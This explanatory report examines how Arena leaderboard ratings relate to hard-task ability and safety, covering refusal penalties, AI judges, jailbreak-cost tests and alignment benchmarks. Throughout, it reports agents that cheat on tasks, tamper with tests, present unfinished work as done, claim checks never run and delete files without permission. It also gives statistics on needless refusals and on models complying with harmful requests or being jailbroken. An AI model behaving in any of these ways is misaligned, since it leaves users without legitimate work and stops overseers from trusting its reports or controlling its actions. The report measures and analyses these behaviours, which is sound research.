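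Agent Arena still partly measures users' approval. Confirmed success, praise and steerability all depend on how the user reacts, and Arena says that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, so users could approve of work that isn't done. Most of the jobs are also much easier than research physics. A high score is good evidence that a model is useful for the work people bring to the site, but weaker evidence of how well it does on the hardest tasks.

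### How large does a gap have to be?

A large gap on the text board does carry information about hard tasks. How much depends on how closely ratings follow hard-task ability (the correlation, r) and how widely the ratings spread (their standard deviation, s). If both quantities are normally distributed, the chance that the higher-rated of two models is also better at hard tasks is

Φ( r × d / (s × √(2(1 − r²))) )

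where d is the rating gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes a spread of 100 points. That is close to the spread among Ramaswamy and colleagues' 24 models, which would be about 90 points if their ratings were evenly spaced.

| Gap on the text board | Chance if r = 0.73 | Chance if r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 53% | 56% |
| 20 points | 56% | 61% |
| 50 points | 65% | 77% |
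| 100 points | 77% | 93% |
| 200 points | 93% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, a gap below 20 points predicts the stronger model on hard tasks only slightly better than a coin toss, and the whole November top ten spans 26 points. A gap of 50 points is a useful hint, and one of 100 points is fairly strong evidence. These are rough estimates for hard tasks in general. If a skill is only weakly related to votes, as competition mathematics may be, even a 100-point gap could be very weak evidence. The table's estimates also assume exact ratings, so they apply only to gaps larger than their margin of error.

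Smaller gaps can be informative on boards whose prompts are closer to the task, such as the Expert and web-development boards. The web-development board closely matches Agent Arena, which suggests that its gaps reflect real differences between models on longer jobs. Smaller gaps can also be informative when voters know the subject. On SciArena, where most of the early votes came from trained researchers, the ratings in Zhao and colleagues' table run from 830 to 1,151. OpenAI's o3 leads Claude 4 Opus there by 80 points, well beyond the margin of error of roughly 28 points implied by the two models' numbers of battles.

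The text board is still useful for its intended purpose. Arena introduces it with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and voters' preferences are a large part of what a user needs to answer that. On the same page, Arena recommends Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro for "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price". That may be excellent advice for someone who mostly writes emails, but the model's 30th place on the agent board, with a net improvement of 1%, is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to finish a long software job.

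## What happens to a rating when a model refuses?

A refusal usually loses the vote, whether or not it was the right response, because the voter made the request. Suppose a tenant asks for an email telling a landlord to return a deposit or face a claim in court. One model writes the email and the other refuses to help with legal threats. The tenant votes for the email, so the second model's rating drops slightly. The drop is fair because the request was harmless.

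Now suppose a fraudster asks for an email that appears to come from the landlord and tells tenants to pay their rent into a new account. If one model writes it and the other declines, the fraudster votes for the email, and Arena again records a win for the model that answered. The tenants who might lose their rent have no vote. If both models comply, the fraudster votes for the more convincing email. If both decline, the fraudster will probably choose a tie or "both are bad", which gives each model half a point.

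### How refusals did in 50,000 battles

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the penalty in 49,938 Arena battles, each with one prompt and two answers. To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled 3,500 answers by hand from battles where at least one model had used such a phrase. A refusal counted as ethical if the model cited law, morality or safety, and as technical if it cited something it couldn't do or didn't know, such as today's gold price. An answer that gave a warning of either kind but still attempted the task counted as a disclaimer. Pasch then trained a small language model on these labels to sort the remaining answers. It correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers held out from training.

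| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Tie | Lose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 46% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 35% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 29% |

(The expected scores follow from the other columns, with a tie counting as half a win.)

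A model that always did as badly as the ethical refusals would be rated about 160 Elo points below its opponents, or about 320 points below if ties were excluded. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of battles and technical refusals won 13%. The overall win rates are higher because the other model sometimes refused too, which probably also explains many of the ties.

Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW* that Pasch made no adjustment to isolate the causal effect of refusing. This matters less than it would in most studies because both answers in a battle respond to the same prompt and face the same voter, so an odd prompt or a harsh voter can't explain why the refusing side lost. Weaker models might refuse more often, but an ethical refusal was still associated with a win rate 37 percentage points lower after Pasch controlled for the two models, the length of their answers and whether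 the opponent also refused.

The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The votes seem to come from the same set that Huang and colleagues used, in which early versions of GPT-4 led. Models may refuse less often now, or more politely.

### Do voters accept a justified refusal?

Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The filter didn't flag 70% of the prompts, and many of those were requests for harmless jokes or for help with cheating in a video game. Ethical refusals won 11% of battles on the flagged prompts, somewhat more than the 7% they won on the unflagged ones.

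Refusals did better on prompts that the filter flagged as illicit, with 15% wins, 51% ties and 34% losses, for an expected score of about 40%. Part of the improvement may come from ties between two refusals rather than from approval of refusing, because both models are more likely to refuse a plainly illegal request. Refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won on these prompts. On prompts flagged as sexual or violent, they won only 5% of the time.

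Among ethical refusals, an answer one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and answers that engaged with the topic of the prompt did slightly better than stock phrases. So a model that explains why it won't write the fake landlord's email and offers to help with something legitimate should lose fewer votes than one that says only "I can't help with that."

### AI judges are kinder to refusals

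Many benchmarks use a language model in place of human voters, on the assumption that it will vote roughly as people do. Pasch (2025) tested this assumption on refusals in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same battles.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: win / tie / lose | Expected score | Technical refusals: win / tie / lose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
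| Arena's voters | 8 / 41 / 51 | 29% | 16 / 39 / 46 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 31 / 19 / 50 | 41% | 27 / 14 / 59 | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 / 15 / 58 | 35% | 24 / 9 / 66 | 29% |

Pasch emphasizes that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when people were. That exaggerates the difference, because the AI judges seldom declared ties and so awarded more wins of every kind. Expected scores are a fairer comparison, and they still show a clear disagreement, with people penalizing ethical refusals more than technical ones and both AI judges doing the opposite.

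Pasch calls this "moderation bias" and suggests that companies train their models to value refusals on safety grounds, so those models reward refusals by other models. The AI judge also had no use for the answer, a simpler factor that may contribute. Neither kind of judge was asked whether refusing was correct. GPT-4o's leniency seems sensible for the fraudulent email but mistaken for the video game. A cautious model will therefore tend to rank higher on leaderboards where an AI judge decides than on those where people vote.

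### PaLM 2 and Claude in 2023

Within a month of opening Chatbot Arena, LMSYS noticed that refusals lowered a model's rating. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) put Google's new PaLM 2 in sixth place with 1,042 points, 12 behind the much smaller Vicuna-13B. PaLM 2 refused to pretend to be a Linux terminal, turned down some easy factual questions and tended not to answer in languages other than English.

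LMSYS roughly estimated that PaLM 2 had lost 20.9% of battles by refusing, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all its battles or only of those it lost. If PaLM 2 had instead split those battles evenly, its rating would have been about 75 points higher if the figure covers all its battles, or about 35 points higher if it covers only losses and PaLM 2 lost about half its battles. Either gain would have put it above Vicuna but still below GPT-3.5, which was 101 points ahead. LMSYS also recalculated the ratings without non-English conversations and PaLM 2's refusals, and described the result as a hypothetical upper bound for the model.

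LMSYS called the penalty "a flaw in the chatbot arena methodology", because casual users punish a model more for not answering than for being subtly wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) supports this with a later experiment in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but people still preferred the made-up answers.

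Anthropic's Claude models are the better-known case. In the May 2023 ranking, the first Claude was second only to GPT-4 and led GPT-3.5 by 52 points. In December, the newer Claude 2.1 led GPT-3.5 by just 6 points, 1,118 to 1,112, in LMSYS's table. The original model hadn't collapsed in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, from March 2024, lists it at 1,146, or 28 points above Claude 2.1's December score. (The dates differ, so the 28 points are approximate.)

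Refusals are an obvious possible explanation for Claude 2.1's lower rating than its predecessor's, but the ratings can't confirm it. LMSYS's December post offers no explanation for Claude's ratings. If refusals accounted for the whole difference, and each one cut Claude 2.1's expected score from 50% to 10%, its refusal rate would have had to be about 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. That is a large increase, given that refusals of both kinds made up about 6% of all answers in Pasch's data. A change in the prompts, or weaker answers, could account for some of the difference.

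### What does Arena do with unsafe prompts?

Arena's published rules don't make clear whether a vote on a harmful request counts. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of its policy, covers which models qualify, how often each one appears and what data labs receive. It doesn't mention unsafe prompts, moderation or refusals, and neither does the current version. None of the published filters for removing votes checks for harmful content.

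Some harmful prompts have reached the vote data. Pasch's battles include 796 refusals of prompts that OpenAI's filter flagged. Both models in a battle may have refused the same prompt, so these refusals could come from as few as 398 battles, or 0.8% of the total. The share of battles with flagged prompts is higher if models answered some of them. But many of these prompts were just crude or violent, and answering them wouldn't have helped anyone commit a crime.

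Ratings can be calculated without refusals, as the PaLM 2 recalculation showed. Pasch has published the refusal classifier, so anyone could use it to remove refusals from the votes that Arena releases and fit the ratings again. The new ratings would reflect how good a model's answers are when it does answer, which is useful to someone whose requests never trigger a refusal.

### How many points can refusals cost?

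A model that needlessly refuses an extra 2% of prompts would lose about 6 rating points relative to an otherwise equal model if it won 10% of its battles on those prompts instead of 50%. Its overall expected score would fall by 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percentage points, and near even odds, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points.

The 10% assumption is deliberately harsh. In Pasch's data, refusals of unflagged prompts had an expected score of about 26%, counting ties. The table shows how many rating points a model loses by refusing under different assumptions.

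| Extra share of prompts refused | Expected score of 26% on them | Expected score of 10% | Loses every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 5% | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 17 | 28 | 35 |

Style control probably reduces these rating losses, because refusals tend to be short and the fit already predicts lower scores for short answers. With the 2024 coefficient of 43 points, a refusal two standard deviations shorter than the rival answer has an expected score of 38% based on length alone. If refusals score 10% and occur on 2% of prompts, the rating falls by about 4 points, compared with 6 without style control.

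The top row covers serious harm. For a safety test of AI agents in December 2026, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, or about 0.4%. Suppose harmful requests made up that share of battles, and a model refused them all and lost every time, instead of winning half of them against an equally good model. Its expected score would fall by 0.2 percentage points, or 1.4 rating points. The narrowest interval among the leading text models in November was ±3, so this loss would be too small to detect. To have even a 50% chance of detecting a gap that small between two models, each would need about 470,000 votes, more than five times as many as any model in the November top ten had.

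The 0.4% is only an illustration, because Arena selected the 735 requests for a test rather than at random. They also came from agent sessions, where people may ask for different things than they do in a battle. But even if the share were five times as high, always refusing would lower a model's rating by no more than 7 points.

A model that often refuses harmless requests can therefore lose rating points, 10 or 20 in a bad case. Whether a model helps with serious harm can hardly affect its rating, and the small effect it does have favours models that help.

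### What developers gain by refusing less

Labs have a commercial reason to avoid refusals even if they ignore Arena. Kireyev searched chat logs for cases where the same model, largely by chance, refused a prompt in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another, then compared what the users did next. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The remaining models showed no clear effect.

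When a model's refusals drive users away, competitors can gain them. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to estimate what people want from a model when some of their prompts are risky. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, so weaker open models could compete on the risky prompts. They also estimate that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen the proprietary companies' hold on the market.

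Arena adds a public score to this, and labs do tune for it. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explaining that the released version of Llama 4 ranked lower because it wasn't tuned for Arena. A lab that tests private variants can see which one gets more votes. Arena also shares the conversations, so the lab can find the refusals that lost. The April policy allowed a provider to choose its model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which could make refusals rarer or gentler. Labs therefore have an opportunity and a motive to weaken their safeguards to win votes, but this isn't evidence that any of them has done so.

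Much of what voters reward is good for users. A lab can gain points by answering the tenant, or by declining the fraudster in a more helpful way. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded affected whether people considered its behaviour ethically appropriate far more than the user's intentions did. People responded much better to general information without the actionable details than to a flat refusal.

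The easiest way to reduce over-refusals is to make a model less cautious about everything. Suppose one lab removes needless refusals on 2% of prompts and keeps its safeguards against serious harm, while another removes the same refusals and also drops the safeguards. Under the harsher assumptions above, the first lab's model gains about 6 points and the second's gains about 7. No interval on the text board is narrow enough to distinguish these gains.

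## Do gaps predict differences in safety behaviour?

Votes barely reflect how models handle harmful requests, so an Arena rating can't measure a model's safeguards directly. It could still predict them if the labs with the most popular models also did the most careful safety work. In practice, ratings predict safety behaviour weakly. On a benchmark that covers 23 models from Arena's text board, the higher-rated model behaved better in 67% of pairs, but in only 54% of pairs rated within 20 points of each other. Knowing who developed a model is far more useful for predicting its safety behaviour than knowing its rating.

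### Tests of safeguards

The simplest way to test safety is to send a model requests it should refuse and count the refusals. Stanford University's HELM Safety combines HarmBench, a set of such requests, with four other tests, and scores models from 0 to 1 on each. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six leading models of autumn 2025. All six scored at least 0.92 on the other four tests, so nearly all the difference between them comes from HarmBench, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 0.40.

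*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a Safety Index for 56 models. It tests them on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects, because counting refusals alone would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. If the weights were 2 to 1, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67%, and one that got 90% of both kinds right would score 90%. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

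Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This gives a realistic picture of what a determined user could do with each, but differences between open and closed models on the index may partly reflect the classifiers rather than the models themselves.

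*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to help with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 across all fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone. These costs are specific to FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that withstanding its attacks doesn't certify a model as secure.

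On 3 December Arena published the results of its own agent test, built on the 735 harmful requests from users' conversations, which involve cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. The Chinese news outlet ifeng Tech reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that 15 open-weight models attempted each request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and another AI model judged whether the agent had really helped. On average, agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

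M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests, compared with 28.8% across all 15 models. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, M3.1 Flash's figure would have been 1 − 0.558^5, or about 95%. The model must therefore consistently refuse some requests and repeatedly comply with others.

In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before it refused, a failure that chat votes can't measure. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that replied in words first. Agents helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). The test is a preview, with no closed models and no person asking follow-up questions.

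The August edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), published by F5, which sells AI security products, lists each model's security score, CASI, next to its average performance on capability tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 for security and 59.9% for performance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same for security, 97.4, but only 23.7% for performance.

### Tests of agents' conduct

An agent can also misbehave without being asked for anything harmful. In reward hacking, it games the measure of success instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives typical examples, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information left near the task, or tampering with the function that evaluates the agent's work. NIST, the US government's standards institute, connects the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn unintended shortcuts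 that the developer has left open.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. Gray Swan had tested 20 models by December 2026. Of OpenAI's two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

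Voters rate Astra and Neon almost equally for web development, at 1,766 and 1,765 points in IT之家's report for 16 to 22 November, but Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra in Gray Swan's test. Neon's safeguards were also weaker. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Neon and 1.4% with Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%.

Astra had no text rating in that report, but the ratings of OpenAI's other models suggest that a text rating wouldn't have predicted these results either. In Arena's mid-November table, the highest-rated OpenAI model was 23rd with 1,485 points, while Neon had 1,512 on 22 November.

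Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October, is based on real work sessions rather than prepared scenarios. Arena says it counts failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, an average of about 3,300 per model. The failures ranged from deleting files without permission to claiming to have run checks that the agent never ran.

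Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on the index. Opus 5.5 was also fifth on the text board in November, but OpenAI's best model that month was 23rd, and the best from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was 40th. Google's Gemini 4 models, which now lead the text board, were too new or not yet released when the index came out, so their absence from the top of the index isn't evidence against them.

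The Grok results also show that one kind of safety doesn't guarantee another. Grok 4.7 behaved well in ordinary sessions, while its predecessor, Grok 4.5, had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's test. The newer version may have better safeguards too, but a company could train an agent to be honest about its work and still do little to stop people from misusing it.

### The ratings and the safety results side by side

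The table lists models with both a text rating and a safety result. The ratings come from Arena's mid-November table, except Neon's, which dates from 22 November. The reasoning settings in brackets are Arena's, and the safety testers may have used different ones. Higher scores are safer for HarmBench, CASI and the cost of a jailbreak, and lower scores are safer for the percentages of runs.

| Model | Text rating, November 2026 | Safety test | Result |
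|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 | Gray Swan, reward hacking, November 2026 | 8.0% of runs |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 | FAR.AI, cost of a jailbreak, July 2026 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 | F5, CASI, August 2026 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1489 | F5, CASI, August 2026 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 | Arena, harmful agent tasks, December 2026 | 8.4% of runs |
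| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (High) | 1456 | HarmBench, October 2025 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1445 | HarmBench, October 2025 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 1435 | HarmBench, October 2025 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1426 | F5, CASI, August 2026 | 94.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1414 | F5, CASI, August 2026 | 97.4 |
| Grok 4 | 1411 | HarmBench, October 2025 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1327 | HarmBench, October 2025 | 0.66 |

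Each test in the table covers fewer than ten models, too few for a meaningful correlation, but some pairs are still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Llama 4 Maverick by 118 points, so it should win about 66 of 100 battles between them, yet their HarmBench scores are nearly the same. GPT-5 is rated 10 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro but refused far more reliably. Grok 4 is rated 84 points above Maverick but did much worse.

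Some CASI security scores also don't follow the ratings. Opus 5 is rated 75 points above Haiku 4.5 on text but has a slightly lower security score. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, is rated 63 points below Opus 5 and has the same security score.

Some of these measurements are a year older than the ratings. Named model versions mostly stay the same, but a company can change the filters around a model at any time.

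### One benchmark with 23 rated models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models from nine developers, which is enough for a proper comparison. Its 904 scenarios put models under pressure to behave badly and cover 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, resisting manipulation and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user defends a flawed business plan by mentioning experience at a startup accelerator. A model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it gives in to the user's claimed authority. Many scenarios add a more insistent turn only if the model's first answer shows some weakness.

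Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. As a check, 50 people rated 50 of the conversations, with five ratings per conversation. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score and were within one point of it 84% of the time. But the specific faults it identified seldom matched those that people identified, so its overall scores are more trustworthy than its lists of faults.

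Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 4.66 and Mistral Large 3 last with 2.92. Arena has text ratings for every model except Qwen3 14B. Across the other 23, the rank correlation between the mid-November text ratings and the benchmark scores is 0.51, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. (Some matches are approximate, because Arena rates several versions or settings of some models.)

The 23 models form 253 pairs. The table shows how often the model with the higher text rating also had the higher benchmark score.

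| Rating gap | Pairs | Higher-rated model behaved better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or less | 56 | 54% |
| 21 to 99 points | 154 | 64% |
| 100 points or more | 43 | 95% |

All 43 pairs with a gap of 100 points include one of the same seven low-rated models, so they are weaker evidence than 43 independent tests would be. Gaps of 20 points or less predicted better behaviour hardly more often than chance.

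A model can be rated above another by well over the margin of error and still do worse on safety. Mistral Large 3 is 63 points above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on text, so voters should prefer it in about 59 of 100 battles. But it handled 43% of the benchmark's scenarios well, compared with 67% for gpt-oss-120b.

Ratings should be even less useful for choosing among the current leaders. The 23 models have ratings from 1,318 to 1,486, a range more than six times as wide as that of the November top ten. The ordinary correlation between ratings and scores is 0.48. If the relationship were the same at every level, the correlation would be only about 0.09 across a range as narrow as the top ten's.

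The judge is a possible weakness, because it is a Claude model and it put two Claude models at the top. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism towards Claude models and found it negligible. The correlation with ratings is still 0.47 without the three Claude models, so favouritism doesn't explain it.

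### The developer matters more than the rating

One fact about a model helps much more than the others in guessing its benchmark score. The table shows how much each fact reduces the squared error of the guess, compared with guessing the average score for every model.

| Known fact | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Text rating | 23% |
| Open or closed weights | 31% |
| Developer | 85% |

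The last figure somewhat overstates how much the developer explains, because randomly sorting 23 models into nine groups would already explain about 36% of the variation. After the standard adjustment for this, the developer still explains 76%. Anthropic's three models average 4.55 and Mistral's three average 3.04, a difference of 1.5 points on the five-point scale. A 100-point gap in text ratings corresponds to less than half a point on that scale.

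Ratings predict safety behaviour better when both models come from the same company. In 20 of the 24 such pairs (83%), the higher-rated model also behaved more safely, compared with 65% of pairs from different companies. For Google and OpenAI, with four models each, ranking the models by rating gives the same order as ranking them by safety behaviour. Mistral is the main exception, because its highest-rated model had its worst safety score.

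The most likely explanation is that a lab's newer and larger models tend to be both more popular and better trained in safety. Arena also found in its Alignment Index that alignment improves from one generation to the next. This connection is much weaker across companies because some labs put far more work into safety than others. Someone deciding whether to upgrade to a lab's new model can therefore take a large rating gain as a modest sign that the model is also safer, but the same gain over a competitor's model is weaker evidence.

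Petrova and Burden emphasize the difference between closed and open models, which they say averaged 4.05 and 3.41. Their published scores produce those averages only if gpt-oss-120b is counted as closed and Mistral Medium 3.1 as open. But gpt-oss-120b has open weights, and Arena lists Mistral Medium 3.1 as proprietary. Putting both in the right group changes the averages to 4.00 and 3.46 and reduces the difference from 0.65 to 0.54.

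Part of the link between ratings and safety also comes from this divide, because closed models tend to be both higher-rated and better behaved. The rank correlation between rating and score is 0.28 (interval −0.4 to 0.7) among the 12 closed models and 0.32 (−0.4 to 0.8) among the 11 open ones. Each group has so few models that chance could explain both results.

Open weights don't in themselves make a model unsafe. Gpt-oss-120b came seventh of 24, ahead of several well-known closed models. Arena's agent test covered only open-weight models, but their compliance rates ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%. Text ratings would hardly have shown that difference. Thinking Machines and MiniMax made the safest and the least safe model in the test, but in mid-November their best-rated text models were only six points apart, at 1,442 and 1,436.

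A company can put filters and monitors around a model on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that open models are catching up in capability while the difference in security stays the same. If that continues, a small rating gap between an open and a closed model will come with a larger difference in safeguards than it used to.

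### Is safety just another capability?

Ratings should arguably predict safety fairly well, because both ratings and many safety scores broadly follow capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, according to Petrova and Burden's summary. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

One of those benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A model with more factual knowledge will repeat fewer of them, so its score can rise without the model becoming more honest. A rating would predict this kind of "safety" well because it would be predicting knowledge.

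Scores on some other safety tests do not rise with capability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical choices in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability. On the later MASK benchmark, which was designed to separate honesty from accuracy, there was no correlation between honesty and capability. Whether safety correlates with capability therefore depends heavily on how safety is defined.

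Petrova and Burden's results support a moderate link. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability and overall alignment correlated at 0.72. Alignment correlated less strongly with text ratings, although with so few models the difference could be chance.

Human ratings often correlate at about 0.7 with broad sets of capability tests, and capability correlates with alignment at 0.72. If capability were the only thing connecting ratings and alignment, their correlation should be about 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.5, which is almost exactly the correlation in the benchmark. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different groups of models, but it suggests that votes carry little information about safety beyond what they reveal about capability. For someone interested in safety, a capability index is a better starting point than a chat rating, and a safety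 test is better than either.

A second argument for expecting ratings to help is that models that show one good behaviour seem to show others too. Petrova and Burden looked for a common pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for 60% of the variation across the 37 behaviours, and the next for only 8%. They call the first a general alignment factor and compare it to general intelligence in people. If such a factor exists, anything that predicts it also predicts many separate behaviours.

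The data show a clear pattern but don't establish its cause. A developer that trains carefully against deception probably also trains against manipulation and privacy violations, so these behaviours would improve together even if they had nothing else in common. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and the strong effect of the developer makes it more plausible. They also had fewer models than behaviours, which makes this kind of analysis unstable, and used the same AI judge to score everything.

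Self-preservation had a slightly negative correlation with the general alignment factor (−0.11), but with only 24 models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers interpret it as a possible tension between self-preservation and alignment. A safer reading is that a model's general alignment score is of almost no use in predicting how it will behave when threatened with shutdown.

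### Which behaviours could move with ratings?

Ratings are most likely to correlate with behaviour that voters can see in an answer and that benefits them. Avoiding needless refusals is the clearest case, since such refusals lose votes. Factual accuracy should also correlate with ratings to some degree, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and voters catch some of them. The same should be true of following instructions and accepting corrections, because a user who has to correct a model twice has a good reason to vote for the other one.

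Models differ little on some safety behaviours, which leaves little for a rating gap to predict. The models in Petrova and Burden's test averaged 4.65 out of 5 for handling harmful content, with little difference between them. Corrigibility, the category that includes accepting correction and oversight, had the smallest spread of the six categories, at 0.80 points. Highly rated models probably do behave well in these areas, but low-rated models do too.

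Models differed most on behaviours that voters rarely have a chance to judge. Privacy protection scores ranged from 1.22 for Mistral Large 3 to 5.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models' text ratings are only 41 points apart, which means the higher-rated one would be expected to win about 56 of 100 comparisons. When a model helps a user find a stranger's address, the person harmed does not vote on the response. Scores for strategic deception and long-term sabotage varied almost as widely, and voters are unlikely to notice either behaviour.

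More capable agents may reward hack either more or less often. They have less need to cheat because they can do more tasks properly, but they are also better at finding loopholes, and training that rewards results can teach them to use those loopholes. Gray Swan's November results include very capable models with reward-hacking rates from 0.8% to 8.0%, so training seems to matter more than capability. The effect on ratings is also hard to predict, because a user who sees a program pass its tests may be satisfied even if the agent tampered with them.

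Voters often like agreement, so a lab that trained mainly for votes could raise its models' ratings while making them more sycophantic. Petrova and Burden's sycophancy scores ranged from 2.81 to 4.95, so labs evidently differ in how well they resist the incentive to train for agreement.

Safeguards against serious misuse have the weakest connection to votes. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, which train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its reasoning. Most of these layers have no visible effect in an ordinary conversation unless they block a harmless request.
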